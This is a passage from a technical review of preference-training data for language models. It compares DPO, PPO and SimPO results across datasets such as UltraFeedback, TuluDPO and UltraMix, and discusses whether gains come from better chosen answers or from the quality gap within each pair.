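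Some disagreements may have no right answer, because GPT-4 often gave two UltraFeedback answers the same score, which makes the order of the pair arbitrary. On HelpSteer3, Djuhera and colleagues found that removing only the pairs in the wrong order raised the average by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with a large gap between the reward model's scores lowered it by 1.08 and 0.67.

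### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues used the reward scores and some further labels to build a new dataset from all five sources. Llama 3.3 70B rated how clear and specific each prompt was, estimated its difficulty and assigned it to a task category. They then selected pairs as follows:

1. Keep pairs with a prompt rated "good" or "excellent", a difficulty above "very easy", and a chosen answer that the reward model scores above the rejected one.
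2. Within each dataset, drop the quarter of pairs whose chosen answers have the lowest reward scores. For the code pairs, keep only the top fifth.
3. Remove duplicate prompts. This leaves about 170,000 pairs.
4. Add about 17,000 math and coding pairs that pass the order check.
5. Add about 3,000 pairs on reasoning and information-seeking prompts, with high reward scores but prompts rated only "average".

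UltraMix, the final set of 190,000 pairs, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and training the Llama model on it took about 8 hours instead of 11. The model's average score reached 56.04, 5.95 points above the SFT checkpoint. UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on the other seven checkpoints, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

About 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, so it is mostly a filtered version of that dataset. To see which filters mattered, Djuhera and colleagues also trained on mixtures that left some of them out:

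| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO, order check only | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Mixture, order check only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Mixture, all steps except the order check | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix after step 3 (170,000 pairs) | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix (190,000 pairs) | 56.04 | 62.05 |

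The order check adds about three points when the other steps are in place. Used alone, it improves TuluDPO, but the mixture it produces is poor, perhaps because code pairs then make up too much of the data. A developer who wants a simple recipe can get nearly half of UltraMix's advantage for Llama, and over a third for Qwen, by checking the order of the TuluDPO pairs.

The size of the full advantage is less certain. Djuhera and colleagues added the pairs in steps 4 and 5 after the 170,000-pair version trailed TuluDPO on coding and IFEval, so they adjusted the recipe using the same benchmarks they report. They credit the last 3,000 pairs with a 0.68-point rise for Llama, but the published shares of each source imply that this step removed nearly 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs and added almost 12,000 from TuluDPO.

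UltraMix's largest gain over TuluDPO for Llama is on TruthfulQA, where it scores 63.3 against 56.8. The original UltraFeedback contains TruthfulQA questions, but they probably don't explain most of this gain, because TuluDPO leaves them out and reaches 61.3 with the order check alone.

### What capability scores leave out

None of the 14 benchmarks uses a judge to compare open-ended answers. IFEval's prompts come closest to ordinary requests, but an answer can meet every constraint it checks and still be useless. HellaSwag and WinoGrande only require the model to choose from given options.

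A gain of 3.87 points on these tests therefore doesn't measure the gain in helpfulness. In the Tülu team's evaluation, the DPO stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by about 21 points, a much larger change than on most capability benchmarks. Part of that increase could come from style that appeals to the judge, but capability tests can't measure how much, or whether a dataset made answers clearer or more padded.

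The rankings have the same limitation, because these benchmarks barely measure the qualities that HelpSteer's human ratings cover, such as helpfulness and coherence. HelpSteer's low average is therefore weak evidence about its value for a chat assistant. Choosing data by this average would favour math and code. UltraMix has the highest average for all eight checkpoints, but its effect on conversation is unknown.

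Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran an earlier comparison that did include judged answers. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, a model based on Llama 2, and applied DPO with 14 datasets, counting two ways of scoring UltraFeedback. Their instruction-following score averages two versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval. The overall average also covers factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and safety. A selection of the results:

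| Preference data | Who judged | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, mean of aspect scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, single overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI model | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
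| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Site visitors | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

UltraFeedback raised the overall average from 56.8 to 61.0, with gains of 12.7 points in truthfulness and 8.6 in instruction following. Factual knowledge hardly changed with any dataset, which fits the small MMLU gains in the newer study and suggests that the pairs mainly changed how the model answered rather than its knowledge.

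Training on Chatbot Arena votes raised instruction following by 6.5 points, more than any other human-labelled data in the table, but lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. Visitors who ask for something unsafe may also vote against refusals. Data that improves instruction following can therefore undo other parts of a model's training.

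The gain from UltraFeedback was much smaller in the 2026 study, at 1.3 points for the Llama checkpoint and 1.8 for Qwen. The benchmarks differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but newer SFT data may already teach much of what a model would learn from UltraFeedback. Ivison and colleagues repeated their UltraFeedback experiment on Llama 3 8B, which scored higher before DPO than the Llama 2 model and gained less from it, rising from 61.3 to 64.1.

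They concluded that choosing which answer to prefer matters more than the quality of the answers. Later experiments with weak pairs on Tülu-3-8B-SFT test this idea more directly.

### PPO, reward models and prompts

DPO may not learn all it could from preference pairs, because the policy never writes answers during training. Ivison and colleagues compared it with PPO on five datasets. DPO trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. PPO had a higher average score on every dataset, but only by a mean of 0.7 points. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. With UltraFeedback, PPO averaged 62.2 and DPO 61.0.

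The PPO models were far more likely to reason step by step on math problems, which may explain part of their lead in reasoning. On Llama 3 8B, Ivison and colleagues report averages of 64.9 for PPO and 64.1 for DPO, although they write that DPO did better. These results are from 2024 and cover particular settings of both methods, so they don't establish a lasting advantage for PPO.

Better reward models made surprisingly little difference to PPO. When used to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT checkpoint, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved average results by 5.8 points, and a 70-billion-parameter one improved them by 10.3. But when Ivison and colleagues used the same two models for PPO, the policies averaged 62.2 and 62.8. The larger reward model raised GSM8K from 53% to 58%, while most other scores hardly moved.

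Training a 13B reward model on a larger mix of datasets raised its accuracy on the original RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score after PPO fell from 62.2 to 61.6. Malik and colleagues later found a similar gap between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness in PPO.

PPO needs only prompts in its final stage, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. The policy can therefore train on prompts similar to those in a particular task. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70B reward model, the policy's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% after SFT to 62% after PPO. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the policy did worse with any math prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts, perhaps because the reward model couldn't score unfamiliar questions reliably.

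Changing the prompts didn't improve general ability. When Ivison and colleagues replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts with math and coding prompts, the overall average fell slightly with every reward model they tested on the 13B policy. On Llama 3 8B, the same change reduced the average from 65.8 to 58.9, mainly because the reasoning score dropped by 20 points.

### A small model with almost no gain

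*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) reports much smaller gains for GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters. One task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. SFT reached 89.87% accuracy, and adding DPO raised it to 90.05%. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and don't claim that the difference is statistically significant.

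The design of the pairs helps explain this. The chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the only other label. If the model gives these labels scores s_c and s_w, the SFT loss for choosing between them is

−log σ(s_c − s_w)

The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print leaves out the reference model, which makes it

−log σ(β(s_c − s_w))

The two losses differ only in the factor β. Both push the correct label's score above the other label's. Since there are only two labels, the SFT example already identifies the wrong one, so the preference pair adds no information. Consistent with this, DPO without any SFT reached almost the same accuracy, 89.46%.

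Their other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. These pairs did contain something new, but there were very few of them. The score for overlap with Shakespeare's text rose by 0.19 points with 97 pairs, and by 0.28 with 65 pairs from sonnets outside the SFT data. The SFT model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 between random seeds. Using 325 pairs from the same 65 sonnets gave no improvement, so extra rejected answers did not make up for the lack of new prompts.

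## Does the gain come from the comparison or from the better answers in it?

The chosen answer in a preference pair often comes from a much stronger model than the one being trained. For example, the answers in the Tülu 3 preference mix come partly from models with 70 billion parameters or more, while the policy trained on them has eight billion. DPO on such pairs could therefore be just an indirect way of imitating stronger models. SFT on the chosen answers alone would test this. If it produces an equally good model, the rejected answers and the comparison add nothing.

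### A weak teacher and a strong judge

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for this sceptical view in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They distinguish three roles for a strong model: the teacher writes the example answers for SFT, the critic labels the preference pairs, and the evaluator judges the trained model. Popular SFT datasets of the time contained many answers from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels came from the stronger GPT-4. The preference stage may therefore have looked good only because it used a stronger model.

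To test this, they took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT and trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek, in three ways:

1. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 as critic.
3. SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

The small SFT share in the second recipe does little harm, because Llama 7B learned almost as much from a tenth of the SFT prompts as from all of them. Each DPO pair had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model after SFT. GPT-4 then evaluated the resulting models on the original AlpacaEval, using the same prompt template as for the training labels. This should favour DPO, which trains a model on the preferences that the test measures.

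DPO beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than 10 points of win rate, with Llama 7B as the exception. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat DPO for every base model. The same was true with Claude in place of GPT-4. For Mistral 7B, Sharma and colleagues report that DPO added 14.4 points and SFT on GPT-4's answers added about 20. PPO added at most 3.4 points, though they had little computing power for it and trained only a small set of added weights.

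When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, SFT on its answers to 10% of the prompts, followed by DPO on the rest, was little or no better than SFT on its answers to all of them.

In the second recipe, GPT-4 wrote none of the answers, and every chosen answer came from GPT-3.5 or the model itself. DPO still clearly beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, so GPT-4's judgments must have added something. These results therefore don't show that DPO is only a form of imitation. The third recipe shows that GPT-4 was at least as useful for writing answers as for judging them. Using it as a writer may also be cheaper, since a judge has to read two answers to produce one label.

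Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by true quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. A student that imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers gets a higher average reward than one that learns from 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of its own answers. The student's own pairs contain almost no answers from the top of the range, so the labels mostly distinguish poor answers from mediocre ones. If the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher's, preference training could work better than imitation.

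However, the win rate depended far more on which base model was trained than on which model supplied the answers. Llama 7B's win rate was 45.0% when it trained on pairs made with its own answers and 47.6% with pairs made with Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

Two features of the experiment may have favoured SFT. The original AlpacaEval doesn't correct for length, so a model that imitated GPT-4's longer answers could score higher because of length alone. Sharma and colleagues also tried three learning rates for SFT but fixed the learning rate and β for DPO across all the models. Mahadik and colleagues' results show how much a fixed setting can reduce performance. Sharma and colleagues limit their conclusion to AI feedback, because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than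 to write one.

### Pairs with nothing better to copy

A cleaner test uses pairs in which neither answer is better than what the model already writes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can still learn from the difference in quality between the two answers. For the hypothesis to hold, SFT on the chosen answers must hurt the model, or at least not help it, and preference training on the pairs must improve the model beyond the quality of the chosen answers.

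They first filtered UltraFeedback, removing all answers from models with a Chatbot Arena rating near or above that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained two finished instruct models on what remained. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

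SFT on the chosen answers reduced the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 24.9% to 8.9%, while DPO with the same chosen answers raised it to 26.3%. Imitating those answers therefore can't explain DPO's gain, which is small compared with the gap between the two methods.

In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues used the 8B model's own answers as the chosen ones, so training never showed it a chosen answer better than its own. The model answered 50,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data, always taking the most probable next token, and each answer was paired with one from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model's average was 63.9 before this training. DPO that preferred its own answers raised the average to 64.3, while DPO with every label reversed lowered it to 63.2 and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain of 0.4 points is hardly more than the variation between random seeds that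 the Tülu team found. The 1.1-point difference between the two DPO runs is harder to dismiss, because both used exactly the same texts.

A third experiment shows how far a model can move beyond its training examples. Here "quality" is simply the number of section headers in bold type, and the model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
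| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 sections | 6.1 |

No answer in the DPO data had more than three sections, yet the model eventually made almost every word a header. It had learned to write more sections, and nothing in the data showed it when to stop. The same mechanism could raise a useful quality above the level in the examples or exaggerate an accidental one, such as length.

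### Matching Tülu 3 with a 3B model

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, keeping the prompts of the Tülu 3 preference mix but replacing the answers and labels. One small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. Like the Olmo 3 team later, they assumed that the larger model's answer was better. This saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o labels, and with a 3B model writing the chosen answers, generating the data took about 94% less computation.

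The table covers some of the eleven benchmarks. The Qwen columns give the scores of the Qwen 2.5 models that wrote chosen answers. DROP tests reasoning about paragraphs of text.

| Benchmark | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Tülu SFT | After 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs | After 3B-over-1.5B pairs | After Tülu 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 15.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| IFEval | 44.2 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
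| GSM8K | 66.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 79.8 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| MATH | 41.6 | 63.1 | 31.2 | 39.9 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| MMLU | 59.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.5 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| DROP | 14.1 | 31.5 | 61.2 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Average of eleven | 45.8 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models raised the average by 6.2 points, 0.4 more than the Tülu 3 pairs did. Most of that difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, so the two datasets work about equally well. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers lower in the 3B and 1.5B pairs, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44 in the Tülu 3 pairs.

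The chosen answers are weak only on average, though. Qwen 3B scores twice as high as the Tülu checkpoint on MATH, and higher on MMLU and TruthfulQA too. On those tests, the checkpoint may have gained partly by imitating Qwen 3B. Imitation is a poor explanation for the gain on IFEval, where the checkpoint started seven points ahead of Qwen 3B and gained another seven. On AlpacaEval 2, the checkpoint finished with twice Qwen 3B's win rate.

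The 1.5B model is a stricter test because its average is 11.4 points below the checkpoint's. Using its answers as the chosen ones still raised the checkpoint's average by 2.1 points. MATH, where the 1.5B model was ahead, accounts for about 40% of that gain. Without MATH, the average gain is about 1.4 points. The checkpoint gained 3.8 points on GSM8K, where the 1.5B model was almost ten points behind.

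The result doesn't depend on Qwen. Answers from Llama 3.2 3B paired with answers from the 1B version raised the average to 61.1. The pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B also improved another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, while OLMo 2's own preference data raised it to 54.8. Training with SimPO instead of DPO also worked.

The larger model's answer isn't always better, but Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training with GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 using the size rule.

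### How much the gap matters

Geng and colleagues formed all 21 possible pairs of a larger and a smaller model from the seven Qwen 2.5 instruct models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built a dataset from each pair and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on it. To measure the quality gap within each pair, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model on the Tülu scale of 1 to 5.

Models improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points. Beyond that, nearly all the datasets performed about equally well. The Tülu 3 mix fits this pattern, but the dataset that used Qwen 1.5B's answers as the chosen ones produced a smaller gain than its gap would suggest, probably because those answers were so much worse than the checkpoint's own.

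The two datasets that made the model worse both took their chosen answers from Qwen 72B and their rejected answers from either the 32B or the 14B model. Chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this was harmful because even the rejected answers were much better than what the checkpoint could write, so training pushed it away from good behaviour. This is a guess, but it fits the Olmo 3 team's experience with a pool of strong models.

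SFT on a Qwen model's answers improved the checkpoint only if that model was stronger than the checkpoint, and the gain grew with the model's strength. DPO improved the checkpoint with chosen answers of any strength, but the gain levelled off once those answers were about as good as the checkpoint's own. The best DPO run that used the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones improved the checkpoint more than SFT on the 72B model's answers did.

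That last comparison somewhat favors DPO. For each chosen model, Geng and colleagues picked the best of up to six DPO datasets but had only one SFT dataset. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had also already learned from GPT-4o's answers, so it had less to gain from further imitation than the base models in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that weak pairs can work for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label is 1 or 0. A classifier has a list of d weights, θ. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in x, adds the products, and predicts 1 if the sum is positive. The correct labels come from a hidden list of weights, θ*.

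Both lists can be drawn as arrows, and only the angle between them affects accuracy:

error rate = angle between θ and θ* / 180°

A student that is right 80% of the time is therefore 36° away from θ*. Two teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time are 54° and 72° away.

Both teachers label every input, and training pushes the student towards the better teacher's label and away from the other's. The two pushes cancel when the teachers agree. When they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label, which is wrong for some inputs. Averaged over all inputs, the student's weights move in the direction

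θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

where θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the better and the weaker teacher, each divided by its length. The part of this movement that points towards θ* is the difference between the cosines of the two angles. In the example it is cos 54° − cos 72°, or 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. It is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however bad both are. Teachers that are right only 40% and 30% of the time, worse than guessing, give the same 0.28.

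The subtraction also leaves a mixture of the teachers' errors, which can do harm if it reinforces the student's own. With α for the cosine of each angle and 0 for the student, training helps at the start if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0 · s > 0

where s measures how far the teachers' leftover errors point in the same direction as the student's. If there are many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so s is usually close to zero. In the example, the first term is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Training has to stop in time, because the leftover errors eventually outweigh the useful part.

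The factor 1 − α_0² shrinks as the student gets better, so a strong student gains less from the same pair of teachers. The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from similar text and probably share many errors. The theorem also doesn't show that learning from comparisons works better than imitation. In the same setting, copying the 70% teacher for a short time would also help the 80% student, since their errors are unrelated. Imitation would hurt the student from the start only if the teacher were wrong more often than right.

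### The case for better chosen answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) come to nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They argue that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines the result and that the quality of the rejected ones matters much less.

Their theory starts from the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data. Let p_c(y|x) be the probability of answer y among the chosen answers to prompt x, and p_r(y|x) its probability among the rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, the result is

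π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (p_c(y|x) / p_r(y|x))^(1/β)

where ∝ means that the products still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. When β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected answers, π_ref and p_r cancel and the policy equals p_c. In that case DPO is exactly imitation. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO can't be expected to produce answers much better than the chosen ones. Changing the rejected answers may have little effect, they add, if it only affects kinds of answer that are rare among the chosen ones.

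Outside this special case, the formula allows a model to surpass the chosen answers. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, and the model gives the good one 60% of the time. The good answer makes up only 40% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. The ratio of chosen to rejected is 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the good answer and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the bad one. With β = 1, multiplying the model's original probabilities by these ratios gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2, so the trained model gives the good answer 80% of the time. A smaller β would raise that share further. This is delta learning, derived from Pan and colleagues' own formula.

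They also prove that a step of DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data, assuming each answer's probability is separate from the others. But in a real network all answers depend on the same weights, which is how Geng and colleagues' model could learn to write 81 sections from examples with two and three sections.

Pan and colleagues link DPO to SFT most clearly when the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. If β is small, the weight on each DPO update stays close to one half, and with equal weights the updates that lower the probabilities of the rejected answers cancel on average. The policy writes common answers more often, but a given change in probability changes a common answer's log-probability less. These two effects offset each other, and the changes in probability sum to zero because the probabilities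 must add up to 1. This leaves the SFT update on the chosen answers plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model.

This may explain why DPO added so little when GPT-4 was both teacher and critic. Those pairs compared GPT-4's answers with the student's, and GPT-4 presumably preferred its own most of the time. The theorem applies only approximately here, because the student's answers came from a fixed checkpoint rather than the current policy.

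For their experiments, Pan and colleagues also used Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them from "best" to "worst" with a Skywork reward model. They then varied which answers they used. Each score is an average of three runs:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
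| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over the policy's current answers | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best over second-best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, second-worst over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

As the theory predicts, SFT gave similar results to DPO with the policy's current answers as the rejected ones. On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen answers from second-worst to best added 10.7 points, while making the rejected answers worse added only 2.9.

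In the first of those comparisons, improving the chosen answers also widened the gap between them and the worst ones. Pan and colleagues therefore built datasets that separate the two changes. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap at a similar size added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while widening the gap with identical chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

### Do the two results conflict?

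Pan and colleagues started from the same checkpoint as Geng and colleagues, so the starting model can't explain their disagreement. Much of it comes from the choice of benchmark. Pan and colleagues draw their conclusion mainly from AlpacaEval 2, which is one of the eleven tests in Geng and colleagues' average. With the worst answers as rejected, improving the chosen answers from second-best to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.6 points, from 30.9 to 36.5. That gain alone would raise an average of eleven tests by about half a point, which is easy to mistake for a plateau.

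In Pan and colleagues' results, imitating the best answers through SFT accounts for nearly all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 but only about half of it on the other four tests, which are capability benchmarks. On those four, SFT on the best answers added 3.1 points to the checkpoint's average, and DPO with the best and worst answers added 6.2. DPO on the two lowest tiers added 3.3 points, about as much as SFT on the best answers. Improving the chosen answers from second-worst to best added 2.9 points on average, and making the rejected answers worse added 2.2.

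The two papers agree more closely about the gap. Geng and colleagues found that widening it stops helping beyond a certain size, and Pan and colleagues found little benefit from widening gaps that may already have been large enough. One group measured gaps with GPT-4o's scores and the other with a reward model's, so we can't tell what 0.55 points on GPT-4o's scale would be on the reward model's.

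The SFT results are also mostly consistent. SFT on chosen answers helped when the answers came from a stronger model, as in Sharma and colleagues' GPT-4 recipe and with Pan and colleagues' best answers, and hurt when they came from weaker ones. Tunstall and colleagues found that it hurt Zephyr, which fits this pattern less well because the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers were probably often better than Zephyr's own. A developer with access to a much stronger model can therefore get a large part of the benefit by training on its answers, especially on judged chat tests. Without such a model, further SFT is likely to do harm, but pairs of ordinary answers can still help.

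One of Pan and colleagues' experiments doesn't fit either explanation. They took a dataset that pairs the best answers with the second-worst and, for 10% of the prompts, used an answer sampled from the SFT checkpoint in the pair. The average reward scores of the chosen and rejected answers stayed the same, so by that measure neither the quality nor the gap had changed. The AlpacaEval 2 score still rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger gain than from making all the rejected answers worse. GSM8K rose by 1.4 points and TruthfulQA fell by 1.9. With lower-quality chosen answers, the same change added only 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. It can evidently matter which model wrote an answer even when the score doesn't change, perhaps because the checkpoint's answers show mistakes that it actually makes.

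## What do finished instruct models still gain?

Released chat models have normally already had preference training, often on data that outsiders can't get. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of weaker answers and raised its benchmark average by only 0.6 points. Researchers report much larger gains on judged chat tests when the model itself writes both answers in each pair.

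### Sampling from the model itself

The usual procedure needs prompts and a reward model, but no new human labels and no stronger model to write answers. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, describe a typical version:

1. Take the prompts from an existing dataset, in this case UltraFeedback, and discard its answers.
2. Sample five answers to each prompt from the model. They used a temperature of 0.8, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.
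3. Score the five answers with a reward model.
4. Mark the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and drop the other three.
5. Train the model on these pairs with DPO or a variant.

Pan and colleagues count answers as on-policy if they come from the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Online versions of DPO keep sampling new answers during training, but they need a judge or reward model throughout. Generating one batch of answers before training is simpler, but the model in training gradually moves away from the one that generated the batch.

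### Why the model's own answers matter

DPO rescales the probabilities that the reference model already gives. Suppose the policy's usual answers to a prompt have log-probabilities of about −100, and a stronger model's better answer has a log-probability of −300 under the policy. At β = 0.1, the implied preference for the better answer reaches 90% once the gap between the log-ratios reaches 22. Even if the whole gap came from making the better answer more likely, its log-probability would rise only to −278, and the policy would still almost never write it. But a shift of 22 is more than enough to determine which of two answers the policy gives when it already writes both. A smaller β allows larger shifts, which reduces the problem.

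*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, makes the stronger claim that DPO can't teach a response the reference model would never generate. This is true of an answer whose probability is exactly zero, but language models give every possible answer some probability. Off-policy pairs can also change answers that appear nowhere in the dataset, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headers.

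*InCo-DPO* (2025) compares training on pairs of answers written by the model itself with training on pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In both sets, the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst answers. Qwen's pairs gave the Zephyr project's SFT checkpoint a clearly higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than its own pairs did. But two released chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, scored lower with Qwen's pairs than with their own.

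This fits Sharma and colleagues' toy problem, in which a weak student's own answers almost never include a good one. An SFT checkpoint may gain more from a stronger model's answers than it loses because they are unfamiliar. A finished model already writes good answers some of the time, so selecting among its own answers is more useful.

It is less clear which tasks benefit most. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), which also keeps DPO fixed and varies the source of the data, reports that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as math, and makes little difference on open-ended ones. *3D-Properties* (2024) likewise finds that off-policy data hurts on MATH, where the off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions. But in *InCo-DPO*, the source of the answers made a difference for both chat models on AlpacaEval 2, which is open-ended. The disagreement may come from differences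 in the starting models or the off-policy answers.

### SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

If a_c and a_r are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers, SimPO's loss is

loss = −log σ( β(a_c − a_r) − γ )

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues set β to 2.5 and the margin γ to 1.4. The loss falls to 0.693, the value at which DPO starts, only when a_c exceeds a_r by 1.4/2.5 = 0.56. The chosen answer's tokens are then typically about 1.75 times as probable as the rejected answer's. Because there is no reference model to limit how far the policy moves, they rely on a low learning rate and varied data to prevent damage.

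They first scored the sampled answers with a reward model called PairRM and later repeated the experiment with the stronger ArmoRM:

| Test | Start | DPO, PairRM | SimPO, PairRM | DPO, ArmoRM | SimPO, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 36.5 |
| MT-Bench | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
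| MMLU | 67.1 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| ARC | 61.0 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.6 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 56.3 | 63.9 |
| GSM8K | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 | 55.7 |

On pairs ranked by PairRM, SimPO added 18.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary DPO added 14.3, so most of the gain came from the data rather than the new loss. Ranking with ArmoRM instead added another 9.0 points for SimPO and 7.9 for DPO. With PairRM, SimPO's answers were about 5% shorter than the original model's, so extra length can't explain its gain. MT-Bench scores hardly changed, but Meng and colleagues consider the benchmark poor at distinguishing methods, partly because it has only 80 questions.

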